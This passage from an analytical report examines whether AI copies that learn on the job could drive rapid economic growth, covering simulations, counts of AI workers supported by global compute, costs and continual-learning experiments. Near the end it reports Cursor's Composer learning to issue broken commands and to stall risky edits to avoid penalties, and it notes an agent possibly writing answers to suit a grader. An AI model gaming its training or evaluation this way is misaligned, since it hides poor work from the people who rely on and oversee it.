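In the extreme scenario, productivity rises by 13 percent and GDP by 32 percent. Most of the difference comes from capital, which is 56 percent higher than it would have been without AI. The extra capital more than makes up for the output lost to unemployment.

An economy would have to build this capital in about three and a half years. Korinek and colleagues put the capital stock before AI at 3.5 years of output and wear and tear at 5 percent a year. On those figures, the economy would have to invest roughly three quarters of GDP over the period to reach the 2030 stock, compared with about a quarter in normal times. Computers wear out much faster than 5 percent a year, so the requirement could be higher.

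The simulation assumes that the capital stock rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the price of renting capital, rather than modelling the decision to save. The paper acknowledges that this is more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide, but justifies it by noting that investors worldwide finance computing and that builders can finish a data centre in a year or two. Foreign money could pay for part of the increase, but the model leaves out other countries. If several of them attempted the same expansion at once, they would compete for the same funds and chips.

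Slower investment would change the result for workers more than the result for output.

| Rise in capital for a 1 percent rise in its rental price | GDP in the extreme scenario | Average wage in the extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | +21 percent | −9 percent |
| 3 percent (main version) | +32 percent | +10 percent |
| 6 percent | +37 percent | +18 percent |
| Unlimited | +43 percent | +30 percent |

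Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. If capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it, and wages fall even as output rises by a fifth.

An input-output calculation estimates growth from how much equipment is needed to make more equipment and how long that takes. For example, a group of automated factories and robots worth 100 might produce another 50 worth of factories and robots a year, while 10 worth wears out. If new equipment starts work immediately, the group grows at a continuous rate of 40 percent a year. If it takes a year to build and install, growth falls to about 28 percent, because the amount arriving today depends on how many factories there were a year ago. And if each robot needs a part whose supply grows by only 15 percent a year, the number of robots cannot grow faster than that for long, even if the factories could build more.

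The economy as a whole grows more slowly than this imaginary group. If a country's capital is worth 3.5 years of output and 5 percent of it wears out each year, reinvesting all output would expand that capital by about 24 percent a year. A robot industry might grow much faster than this average, because the country's capital includes houses and roads, which don't produce more houses and roads. But growth above 30 percent for the whole economy would require capital to become much more productive than it is now. Copies of the AI might achieve this by keeping machines running day and night. Most of the physical work involved requires robots, which are missing from Anthropic's simulation. *GATE* includes the extra cost of fast expansion but does not itemize the parts and materials it would use up.

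### What the public expects

Anthropic also commissioned a survey of 10,980 American adults in August 2026. Respondents predicted what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would replace workers or help them, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a new occupation. They were not asked to predict growth or unemployment. Korinek and colleagues then ran the answers through their model.

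Fifty-two percent of respondents expected AI to be able to run a small online business with no employees by 2030, and 19 percent thought it already could. Thirty-nine percent expected AI to make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, while 40 percent said it never would. The median respondent thought AI would be able to do six of eight listed tasks by 2030, but that people would use it for only 40 percent of what it could do.

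Among the 3,259 people who answered all five questions, the median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher in 2030 than without AI, and growth of 5.3 percent, which is close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, growth ranged from 3 to 10 percent. According to Anthropic, about a tenth of all respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario.

The median depends heavily on how the survey asked about AI's abilities. An answer of six tasks out of eight translates into 71 percent of cognitive work. But when employed people were asked what share of their own working hours would go to tasks that AI could do about as well as they could by 2030, the median answer in cognitive occupations was 27 percent. Using that figure in the model would give 17 percent of all tasks, less than in the modest scenario. With the other median answers unchanged, the productivity gain would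 fall from about 4.6 percent to 1.8 percent. People know their own jobs better than other people's, though they may also be reluctant to think that a machine could do their work.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about economics

A single growth forecast combines a view about AI progress with a view about its economic effects. Suppose one forecaster sees a 10 percent chance of rapid AI progress and expects 6 percent growth if it happens. Another sees a 50 percent chance but expects only 2.8 percent growth. Both expect 2 percent growth otherwise, so both give an average forecast of 2.4 percent. Only forecasts made for a stated level of AI progress would show that they disagree about its economic effects.

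In the forecasts collected by Karger and colleagues (2026), median growth was 2.5 percent, rising to about 4 percent assuming rapid AI progress. Even the higher figure is far below the 15.4 percent in Anthropic's extreme scenario. If the forecasters and the modellers mean roughly the same thing by rapid progress, doubt about whether capable AI will arrive cannot explain the gap. The typical forecaster must expect slow adoption, persistent weak links or a shortage of capital, or must think that models of this kind miss something.

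In Anthropic's simulation, moving from the modest scenario to the extreme one, with capital responding as in the main version, raises the gain in GDP from 1.6 to 32 percent. Keeping the extreme assumptions about AI and changing only the response of capital gives gains between 21 and 43 percent. In this model, disagreements about GDP are therefore mostly about AI and how widely firms use it. The response of capital matters more for wages, since the average wage can end up 9 percent lower or 30 percent higher under the same assumptions about AI. Neither comparison varies σ, which was one of the main sources of disagreement in the theoretical models.

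### What each simulation takes for granted

The two simulations assume different parts of the claim that Sutskever and Patel discussed.

| Condition | *GATE* | Korinek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI learns jobs as people do | Assumes that enough training gives AI every skill | Assume how many tasks AI affects |
| Copies are many and cheap | Calculates their number from investment and prices | Assume a cost saving for each task |
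| Learning is pooled | Assumes it, since all copies use one trained model | Leave it out |
| Firms and laws allow wide deployment | Assumes that AI does any task where it pays | Assume a rate of adoption |
| Output rises fast | Calculates it | Calculate it |
| Gains are uneven | Leaves out wages and separate countries | Calculate it for two groups of workers and for capital |

Researchers could test whether the expected number of cheap copies appears by comparing the Epoch AI model's predictions for investment and computing with actual outcomes. The model would first need realistic parameters, and Epoch AI lists fitting it to real-world data as future work. A version that reproduced actual investment since 2025 might predict much slower growth than the default version.

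Anthropic's model is easier to test on deployment and on the division of the gains, because government surveys already measure AI use, wages and unemployment. But the three scenarios hardly differ before the end of 2027, so ordinary growth and low unemployment until then would be consistent with all of them, including the extreme one.

Both simulations record only whether AI can do a task, so they could not test whether it learns on the job. An AI trained in advance for every job would produce the same figures as one that had learned each job by doing it.

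## How many AI workers the world's computers could run

The number of copies firms could run today depends on the existing supply of chips. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated this number for OpenAI, whose leading model was then GPT-5. Epoch AI compared the amount of text OpenAI's models produce in a day with the amount a person processes in a working day.

AI models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily output in two ways, from its chips and from its usage. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip) for running models, enough for about $10^{25}$ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. For the usage estimate, ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, and at 4,000 tokens each that makes 16 trillion tokens.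 Software developers using the models directly would add perhaps 4 trillion more. Combining the two methods gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day.

The number of tokens in a day's work is much harder to estimate. People think at around 380 words a minute, which is about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens, over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million digital workers. But this treats a token from GPT-5 as equal to a token of human thought, so Epoch AI also used software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, so a day's work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens. That gives 2.4 to 24 million digital workers.

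Epoch AI's combined median is 7 million AI workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the range from the software tasks, so the figure for human thought seems to affect mainly the top of the interval. Neither conversion suits every job. For example, GPT-5 translates a document with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would take.

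### A check against the brain

Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that a copy needs as much computing as a brain, about $10^{15}$ operations a second. That is $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations in 24 hours, so OpenAI's $10^{25}$ would be enough for about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and calls it around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only about 60 times larger than 116,000. The factor of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 or 60 million, so it may come from an earlier version of the calculation.

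Even a ratio of 60 is probably too high, because a digital worker represents eight hours of work a day, while the calculation counts 24 hours of computing for each brain. Counting only eight hours gives about 350,000 workers and lowers the ratio to 20. That gap is still large, but 350,000 is only just below Epoch AI's interval, and nobody knows the brain's computing power to within a factor of ten.

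### The sum with newer figures

Epoch AI's median implies about 15 digital workers for every H100 that runs models. The table applies that rate to newer chip counts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used about half of them for inference. It estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI together had about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million were operating worldwide. The table assumes that everyone used half their chips for inference, as OpenAI did.

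| Chips at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents for inference | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.87 million | 13 million |
| Five leading developers | 3.1 million | 45 million |
| World | 6 to 8 million | 90 to 120 million |

The world figure is an upper limit for that date, since many of those chips are used for other work, such as recommending videos or choosing advertisements. All three figures depend on the original estimate, whose uncertainty range spans a factor of 750.

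*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a post on the personal blog 01.me, estimates that the world's chips could run 6.8 million agents at once in early 2026. (An agent is a copy that works through a task in many steps without waiting for instructions.) The post assumes 6 million chips, 60 percent of them used for inference, with each group of eight running 15 agents that each write 100 tokens a second. Chips can work three shifts a day, so this is equivalent to about 20 million agents each working one eight-hour shift. Using Epoch AI's count of chips would raise that to 40 to 54 million, about half the world figure in the table. That is fairly close agreement for two methods that share so little.

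The number of tokens served has risen faster than the number of chips. Google's models processed over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026, seven times as many as a year earlier, according to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026). Part of that traffic comes from outside developers and firms that send work directly to the models. Their use reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026), up from 7 billion in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). That is about 46 trillion tokens a day, enough for 6 to 58 million digital workers if each uses 0.8 to 8 million tokens per working day.

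But Google counts tokens "processed", which presumably includes what the models read. An agent may read a long file many times to change one line. If nine tenths of the tokens were read rather than written, the range would fall to between 0.6 and 6 million.

Models also now write far more tokens for each answer because they reason at length first. Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in February 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, or 133 billion tokens. Epoch AI's figure of 19 trillion for 2025 is over 140 times that, while OpenAI's chips had multiplied only about elevenfold since the end of 2023. Greater efficiency explains some of the difference, but much of it is probably extra reasoning, so growth in tokens is a poor guide to growth in work done.

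All these figures describe capacity, and far fewer agents have been observed running. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. If each wrote 100 tokens a second around the clock, they would do the work of roughly 30,000 to 300,000 people by the software-task measure. At the blog's rate of 15 agents to eight chips, they would occupy about 16,000 chips, just over 1 percent of the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The figure covers one platform and excludes agents that customers run, and some of the agents counted may have been idle or doing work that nobody used. Still, 30,000 is about three times the number of people Epoch AI estimates all the leading AI developers employed in 2025.

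### What a copy costs and what a person costs

A software engineer might earn 50 to 100 dollars for an hour of debugging. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-5 could do a task of that length for 1 to 10 dollars, at a price of 10 dollars per million tokens. Better models cost more in early 2026, at 15 dollars per million tokens for GPT-5.4 and 25 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to 01.me. If they needed as many tokens as GPT-5, the same task would cost up to 15 or 25 dollars, still well below the engineer's pay.

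Checking an AI's work can use up much of the saving from using it. Suppose an attempt costs 5 dollars and fails half the time, and an engineer paid 75 dollars an hour spends 15 minutes checking each one. Each attempt then costs about 24 dollars, and each success about 48. Compared with an hour of the engineer's time, that saves 37 percent, down from 93 percent if every attempt succeeded and needed no checking. Checking accounts for about four fifths of the cost.

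01.me estimates that a full-time agent working 160 hours a month would cost $864 on GPT-5.4 and $1,440 on Opus 4.6, while the engineer would earn $8,000 to $16,000. OpenAI has begun selling similar agents. *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (Shivam, 2026) describes always-on agents called Dots and a new $500 monthly plan for heavy users, but the subscription price doesn't show how many hours of work OpenAI will supply.

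Most of what customers pay is profit and overhead. The blog estimates that the chips, buildings and electricity for one agent cost 125 dollars a month, including about 30 for electricity. Once a software company has built a product on the model, customers pay about 2,950. These are one blogger's estimates, but they suggest that competition could lower prices a long way without any technical progress. That matters most where wages are low. In Coefficient Giving's example from Lilongwe, an office worker costs 2,000 dollars a year, far less than an agent at 864 dollars a month, or about 10,400 a year. At 125 dollars a month, the agent would cost 1,500 a year, which is less than the worker.

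The same figures can be used to check Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for explosive growth, that a copy cost no more than 15,000 dollars to set up. If a chip costs 30,000 dollars and supports 15 digital workers, each worker needs about 2,000 dollars' worth of chip. Servers and buildings add to that, but the total would still be well below 15,000 dollars. At the low end of Epoch AI's interval, however, each worker needs 36,000 dollars' worth of chips. The condition also applies to copies that can do any job, whereas a digital worker does only the tasks AI can already do.

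### From millions to billions

Seven million AI workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. But the world has about 3.5 billion human workers, and AI workers add little to total output until their number begins to approach that. Growing from 7 million to 3.5 billion takes a 500-fold increase, or about nine doublings.

| Digital workers at the start | Doublings to reach 3.5 billion | Years at 3 times a year | Years at 4 times a year |
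|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million (OpenAI, 2025 estimate) | 9.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| 13 million (OpenAI, newer chip count) | 8.1 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| 45 million (five leading developers) | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| 100 million (world) | 5.1 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

These growth rates are recent. The world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, and OpenAI's quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. Matching only the world's roughly one billion office and professional workers, whom AI could replace without robots, would take about two fewer doublings.

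OpenAI's computing has grown faster than the world's partly because the company has taken a larger share of the world's chips, which it cannot do for long. In an example from Epoch AI, the two largest users start with 20 percent of the world's computing and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. They would hold about 80 percent within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as the industry could make chips.

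The industry would also struggle to keep tripling its stock. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching 1 trillion dollars a year, almost 1 percent of world output. Once the leading developers had used up the slack, fourfold growth would require spending to more than double every year, even allowing for cheaper chips. Even if spending only doubled each year from 1 trillion dollars in 2027, it would reach 16 trillion in 2031, about a seventh of present world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. In that case, a boom would have to begin well before there were enough copies to match the human workforce.

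If spending instead stayed at its 2025 level and computing power per dollar kept rising by about 30 percent a year, the world's stock of computing power would grow by 87 percent in the first year, 60 percent in the second and 49 percent in the third, ignoring chips that wear out. The number of digital workers would then take nearly ten years to rise from 100 million to 3.5 billion, compared with a little over three years if the stock tripled every year.

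Better software could shorten both periods. One investor's post, *Google earnings Q4 2025*, calculates that Google got 4.5 times as many tokens from each hour of chip time as before, and cites a 90 percent improvement at Microsoft. If tokens per chip doubled and the number of chips tripled each year, 100 million copies would become 3.5 billion in about two years. That assumes developers use the efficiency gain to run more copies, but 01.me predicts they will use it for more capable models until at least 2028.

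### Money, parts and electricity

Investors may become unwilling to fund more computers before the factories reach their limits. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said its capital spending could reach 205 billion dollars in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reported that Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after such spending, was negative for a second consecutive quarter. In that quarter, Alphabet borrowed 28.7 billion dollars and sold 12.4 billion dollars' worth of shares. Chips are also scarce. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent so far that year. The price would rise much further if every employer wanted copies of the AI at once.

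The blog 01.me ranks advanced packaging first among physical limits. The Taiwanese company TSMC does nearly all of this work, which joins a processor to its memory. Fast memory chips rank second, and the three main makers had sold out of them through 2026. Processor manufacturing is third and electricity is last. This ranking is more credible than the blog's forecast of 72 billion digital workers by 2035, because the blog's own figures for chips and efficiency in that year multiply to only about 21 billion.

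Electricity would be the last constraint to bind because the world already produces so much of it. OpenAI's data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If half of that ran 13 million digital workers, each used about 75 watts, averaged over the day. The blog's assumptions imply about 220 watts. At those rates, 3.5 billion digital workers would need between 260 and 760 gigawatts, or roughly 8 to 22 percent of the world's electricity. The world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Newer chips do more computation per watt, but adding even a tenth of the extra supply would take years, since power stations take between two and ten years to build.

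### Why a copy that learns may cost more

These counts are for models that stop learning after training. All customers of such a model use the same weights, so a chip can serve many of them efficiently by reading the weights from memory once and producing a token for each customer.

Copies that each learned a different job by changing their own weights could not share in this way. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion weights for each token. At one byte per weight, a private set of 100 billion takes up 100 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100. In Epoch AI's median case, a chip supports 15 digital workers, with five running at a time over three shifts. Those five would need 500 gigabytes, about six times what the chip has, so the same chips would support about a sixth as many workers, or a little over 1 million instead of 7 million.

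Learning also takes computing power. Training a model on a token requires about three times as many operations as producing one. A copy that learned from everything it wrote would therefore need about four times as much computing power as one that worked without learning, though a developer could reduce this by training on only a small selection of the most useful experience.

A copy could keep what it learns as written notes instead of changing its weights, but it would then have to consult a growing file as it works. Epoch AI points out that memory speed usually limits how fast a model can write when it is working from a lot of text, so long notes would also reduce the number of copies each chip could run.

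The central model that Patel took from Millidge avoids most of this overhead because every copy runs on the same updated weights. Pooled learning is therefore cheaper to run than private learning, which is a problem for firms that want to keep what their copies learn to themselves. A compromise would be to give each firm a small private set of weights on top of the shared ones. At 1 percent of the model's size, this set would take up one gigabyte, which would be worthwhile if it could hold what an employee learns in six months.

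## Experiments on whether AI systems learn on the job

A copy working in an accounts department might learn that one supplier sends every invoice twice. It can keep that lesson in its *context*, the text a model reads each time it produces a word, while the session lasts and the text fits. It can also write the lesson down, and the *harness* (the software that runs the model and gives it tools) can put the note back into the context the next morning. Or the developer can train the model on what happened, which changes the weights so that the copy can use the lesson without having it in its context.

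Training on experience takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce examples of good work. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds that scored well. Few deployed systems do either while they work. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes today's models as largely static once deployed, and most experiments on repeated tasks test only learning through context and notes.

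An AI worker fills its context quickly. By Epoch AI's software-task measure, a digital worker uses 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day, so six months of work (about 125 days) takes between 100 million and a billion. Even at the low end of that range, a context of a million tokens would hold little more than one day's work. Most of the material isn't worth keeping, but a copy has to be good at choosing what to keep if it is to match an employee with six months' experience.

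### Why training on new work can erase old skills

In a neural network, the same weights contribute to many tasks. Training on a new task changes those weights to reduce errors on that task, whatever the effect on the others. Researchers have known since 1989 that this can destroy what a network learned earlier, a problem they call *catastrophic forgetting*.

In one test from *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a language model learned six sets of facts in turn. After learning the five later sets, it kept 19.3 percent of its recall of the first. With rehearsal, in which half the material in each new round came from earlier rounds, it kept 84.8 percent. Even with rehearsal, though, the model recalled an average of only 31 percent of the facts across all six sets, compared with 12.6 percent without it. Training on everything at once would have given roughly 60 percent. Rehearsal also requires keeping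 the old material, which in a firm might include a former client's files.

*RL's Razor* finds that one quantity predicts how much a model forgets:

$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\right].$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\pi$ is the model afterwards, and $x$ is a prompt from the new task $\tau$. The KL term measures how far the new model's probabilities for its possible answers have moved from the old model's, and is zero if they haven't moved. Even when both methods teach a task equally well, reinforcement learning changes these probabilities less than supervised fine-tuning does, and the model forgets less.

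It also learns more slowly, at least in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which trained one small model on science questions. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model faster but damaged more of its internal circuits. An employer would have to weigh the expense of slower learning against the unreliability of a model that forgets.

Developers can try to keep new lessons from overwriting old ones by storing them separately. The method in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) changes only a few entries at a time in a large memory inside the model. The paper cites an earlier finding that as little as 0.01 percent of a model's weights can account for its performance on a particular task. In *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026), simulated robots adapted to five environments in succession. With a separate memory,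 only 2.1 percent of earlier tasks lost more than five points, compared with 34.7 percent with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights on top of the original ones. A developer could save memory by giving each firm a small private set of weights much like LoRA's, but would then need to keep the firm's later lessons from overwriting its earlier ones.

### What experience adds over a run of tasks

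A rising score over a series of tasks isn't enough to show learning, because the later tasks may be easier. The better experiments run each system twice on the same tasks, once with its experience from earlier tasks and once starting afresh on each task.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, did this for six kinds of work, including database queries, sales forecasting and poker. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about a set of product reviews whose tables have cryptic names, and halfway through, a migration renames them. The researchers measured

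$\text{gain} = \dfrac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}.$

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it gains 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 percent. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record of earlier tasks in its context, gained 25.4 percent. The improvement was very uneven. It appeared by the third task in sales forecasting and lasted, but there was hardly any in poker or in work on an unfamiliar codebase.

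Systems that condensed their experience mostly did worse than those that kept all of it. With GPT-5.4 as the model in every case, the results were:

| How the system kept its experience | Gain | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Full record in context | 20.1 percent | 18 dollars |
| Automatic extraction of memories (Mem0) | 20.2 percent | 18 dollars |
| A notepad the model edits | 7.8 percent | 14 dollars |
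| A playbook revised after each task (ACE) | 8.6 percent | 63 dollars |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context works better than dedicated memory systems, although Mem0 equalled it here. Their sequences have tens of tasks, at most 90, so keeping the full record in context is still practical. A six-month record would be too long, and the system would have to condense it.

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) tested agents on sequences of 100 tasks in each of five fields, with feedback after every task. Agents that worked through the tasks in order scored higher than agents that started each task fresh in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 0.38 to 0.62 in healthcare but only from 0.731 to 0.738 in office work. The healthcare gain was largest on questions with one short correct answer, so the agent may partly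 have learned how to write answers to suit the grader. Agents that wrote up their lessons as reusable instructions did about as well as agents that only kept the earlier tasks in context. The weakest model, GPT-4o, wrote more instructions than the others and reused them less.

Experience may speed up work without improving the result. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents series of three to five machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each problem. A quarter of the way through that time, agents that had kept their earlier work led fresh ones by 24 points out of 100. At the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still scored higher with their earlier work than without it. The scoring exaggerates the early lead, because an agent scores zero until it submits something that works, and experienced agents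 did so up to nine minutes sooner. Most of the comparisons also rest on a single pair of runs each. If the pattern holds, an experienced copy saves computing time but does little that a new copy couldn't do with more time.

AI systems carry over only part of what they learn when circumstances change. Asawa and colleagues separated what systems retained when the task changed from what they learned afterwards. GPT-5.4 with a full context retained almost nothing across the changes, so its gain came from repeated exposure to the same version of a task. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with text games whose rules the player has to discover. In one game, the player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, not by working hard. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points a round when the game stayed the same, but by only 2.2 when the characters or layout changed and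 the rules stayed the same. For the stronger Claude Opus 5, the improvement fell only from 4.1 points to 3.5. Agents that transferred badly tended to remember what had worked without working out why, so they kept choosing the third dish on the menu, for example, after the menu had changed.

### How agents compare with people

Li and colleagues also recruited 21 to 30 college students for each game to play it through the same text interface. Each player had five rounds, or ten in the hardest games.

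| Player | Best score | Average over all rounds | Rise from early to late rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Five best students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, no memory between rounds | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |

On this test, the leading agents already learn unfamiliar rules better than a typical student does. The five best students out of more than twenty averaged less than either agent with memory, so the average student must have scored lower still. Li and colleagues stress that top human players reach higher scores than any agent, but they picked the best student after seeing the results. The last row suggests that the agents' improvement came from experience.

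Students varied their approach more than agents did, and after a bad round they reached a new personal best in the next one 33 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for agents. These advantages might matter more in a job. People also seem to learn better in groups. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), human groups reliably improved over repeated coordination games, while groups of language models did not improve over ten games and sometimes got worse.

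A few rounds of a text game are very different from six months in an office, but the tests most like office work don't compare the models with people. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) simulates an intern who has to attend meetings, meet deadlines and find out passwords and procedures that nobody has mentioned. The best of ten models, GLM-5, completed 45 percent of the tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains 120 professional assignments, each with five stages that build on one another. In one, an engineer has to maintain an ageing chip design, from the first review of possible fixes to the notice for customers. Given feedback and a second try at each stage, Claude Opus 5 passed 47.7 percent of the stages and finished 28 of the 120 assignments.

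That result does not by itself show a failure to learn, because an agent that fails one stage forfeits all the later ones. To pass a stage, it must satisfy every item on a checklist that averages 27 items. Opus 5 passed 86 percent of first stages and 70 percent of the final stages it reached, a much smaller decline than the totals suggest, though it presumably reached the end of the easier assignments. The exam didn't include a run with memory wiped between assignments, so its scores can't distinguish what an agent learned from the ability it started with.

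People starting a job also learn from their colleagues. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) adapted agents using records of people helping them write and draw charts. The agents improved, but they still missed 50 to 60 percent of what the human had contributed on colour and visual emphasis in charts. A trial in which AI copies and new hires did the same job over the same months would give better evidence than any of these tests.

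### Products that train on their users' reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on how customers use it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens of use, turns customers' reactions into scores, adjusts all the model's weights, and checks that the new version hasn't become worse at anything important. It can release an update as often as every five hours. In a test comparing versions on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the customer's code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. These are Cursor's own figures, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how many updates produced them.

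An earlier model, Tab, suggests code as the programmer types. Cursor reports that after similar training, Tab made 21 percent fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Tab had learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful but isn't the same as doing more of the programmer's work.

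Each of these updates is in effect a small new release. One customer's corrections are only a tiny part of an average over all customers, so a team with unusual habits would have little influence on the model. Cursor's results are therefore evidence about pooled learning, but they are weak evidence about whether a copy can learn how one workplace does things. The company says it is exploring versions for particular organisations.

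Gains from ordinary model releases are easy to confuse with gains from experience, because releases come months apart and change many things at once. In the games of Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra averaged 15 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness. It also improved more from early to late rounds, by 23.8 points compared with Sol's 14.5, so a new release can also be better at learning. But Sol did nearly as well as Astra when it ran in OpenAI's own harness, so much of the difference may come from the software around the model. A firm whose AI does better after a year can attribute the improvement to experience only if it kept the model and the harness fixed.

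### Pooling what the copies learn

The simplest way for agents to pool what they learn is a shared file of lessons. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents answered questions while reading one another's successes and the rules drawn from them. They reached a 62 percent success rate after 50 questions each, while a single agent working alone needed 500 questions to do as well. The agents therefore learned as much from one another's experience as from their own. However, they were all doing the same kind of task, which is the easiest case.

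Gains from sharing experience shrink when the tasks or the agents differ. *EpiCon* (2026) gave systems a memory built by a different system. Their scores across eleven benchmarks rose by an average of 3.2 points when the memory came from a system with a different model, and by 4.2 points when it came from one with a different harness. In *XferAgent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna did worse on 301 general research tasks with every rival method of sharing experience than it did with no memory. The paper's own method raised its success rate from about 48 to 52 percent, or twelve more tasks.

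Central retraining, which Cursor uses, puts the lessons into the weights of a model that every copy then uses. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) applies this to 96 robots. Human experts train the robots at first. The system then looks for successful attempts by any robot that are relevant to situations where others failed, and trains the shared model on them without further human demonstrations. A developer could instead let each copy change its own weights and then merge the copies by averaging the changes. Changes that moved the same weight in opposite directions would cancel out, so merging risks the same interference that causes forgetting.

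A thousand copies that each work for a month have about 83 person-years of experience to pool. If errors fall in proportion to experience raised to the power −0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, ten times the experience halves the errors.

| Copies sharing a month's experience | Errors, compared with one copy learning alone |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50 percent |
| 100 | 25 percent |
| 1,000 | 13 percent |
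| 1,000,000 | 1.6 percent |

So a thousandfold increase in experience cuts errors to about an eighth. In the earlier example, an agent fails half the time and an engineer checks every attempt. If the failure rate fell to an eighth of its original level, the cost of each success would drop from about 48 dollars to 25, most of which would still pay for the engineer's time. Pooling would save much more if it made the agent so reliable that the engineer no longer had to check every attempt.

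Copies doing the same job at the same time will also meet many of the same cases. If only a tenth of what the thousand copies met was new, the pool would be worth a hundred copies, and errors would fall to a quarter. If nine firms in ten refused to share, errors would be only twice as high as with the full pool. Because errors fall so slowly as the pool grows, a huge pool is less valuable, but secrecy also does less damage, unless the firms that refuse are the only ones doing a particular kind of work. This matters for countries as well as firms, because in Sytsma's model what a leader learns from deployment can add to its advantage.

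Firms can keep some sensitive information out of what their AI agents share. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes a system in which agents share general methods but keep each user's preferences in a private store. This suits a travel agency, whose clients differ mainly in their tastes, but a chip maker or trading firm may need to keep the methods themselves secret.

More copies can't speed up feedback that takes time to arrive. Composer's users react within an hour, which is part of why Cursor can update it so often. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks. A thousand copies approving loans would make 83 person-years of decisions in a month, but it would still take until the following year to see which borrowers defaulted that year.

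Pooling also spreads mistakes. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor threw away training examples containing them and so didn't penalise the failures. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff caught both habits, but the second would otherwise have made editing rates fall steeply. Written lessons can spread mistakes too. In one of Li and colleagues' games, an agent failed to combine two ingredients and wrote itself a rule against many other combinations, one of which would have worked. If a thousand copies had followed that rule, none would have made the attempt that disproved it.

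### Whether the weights have to change

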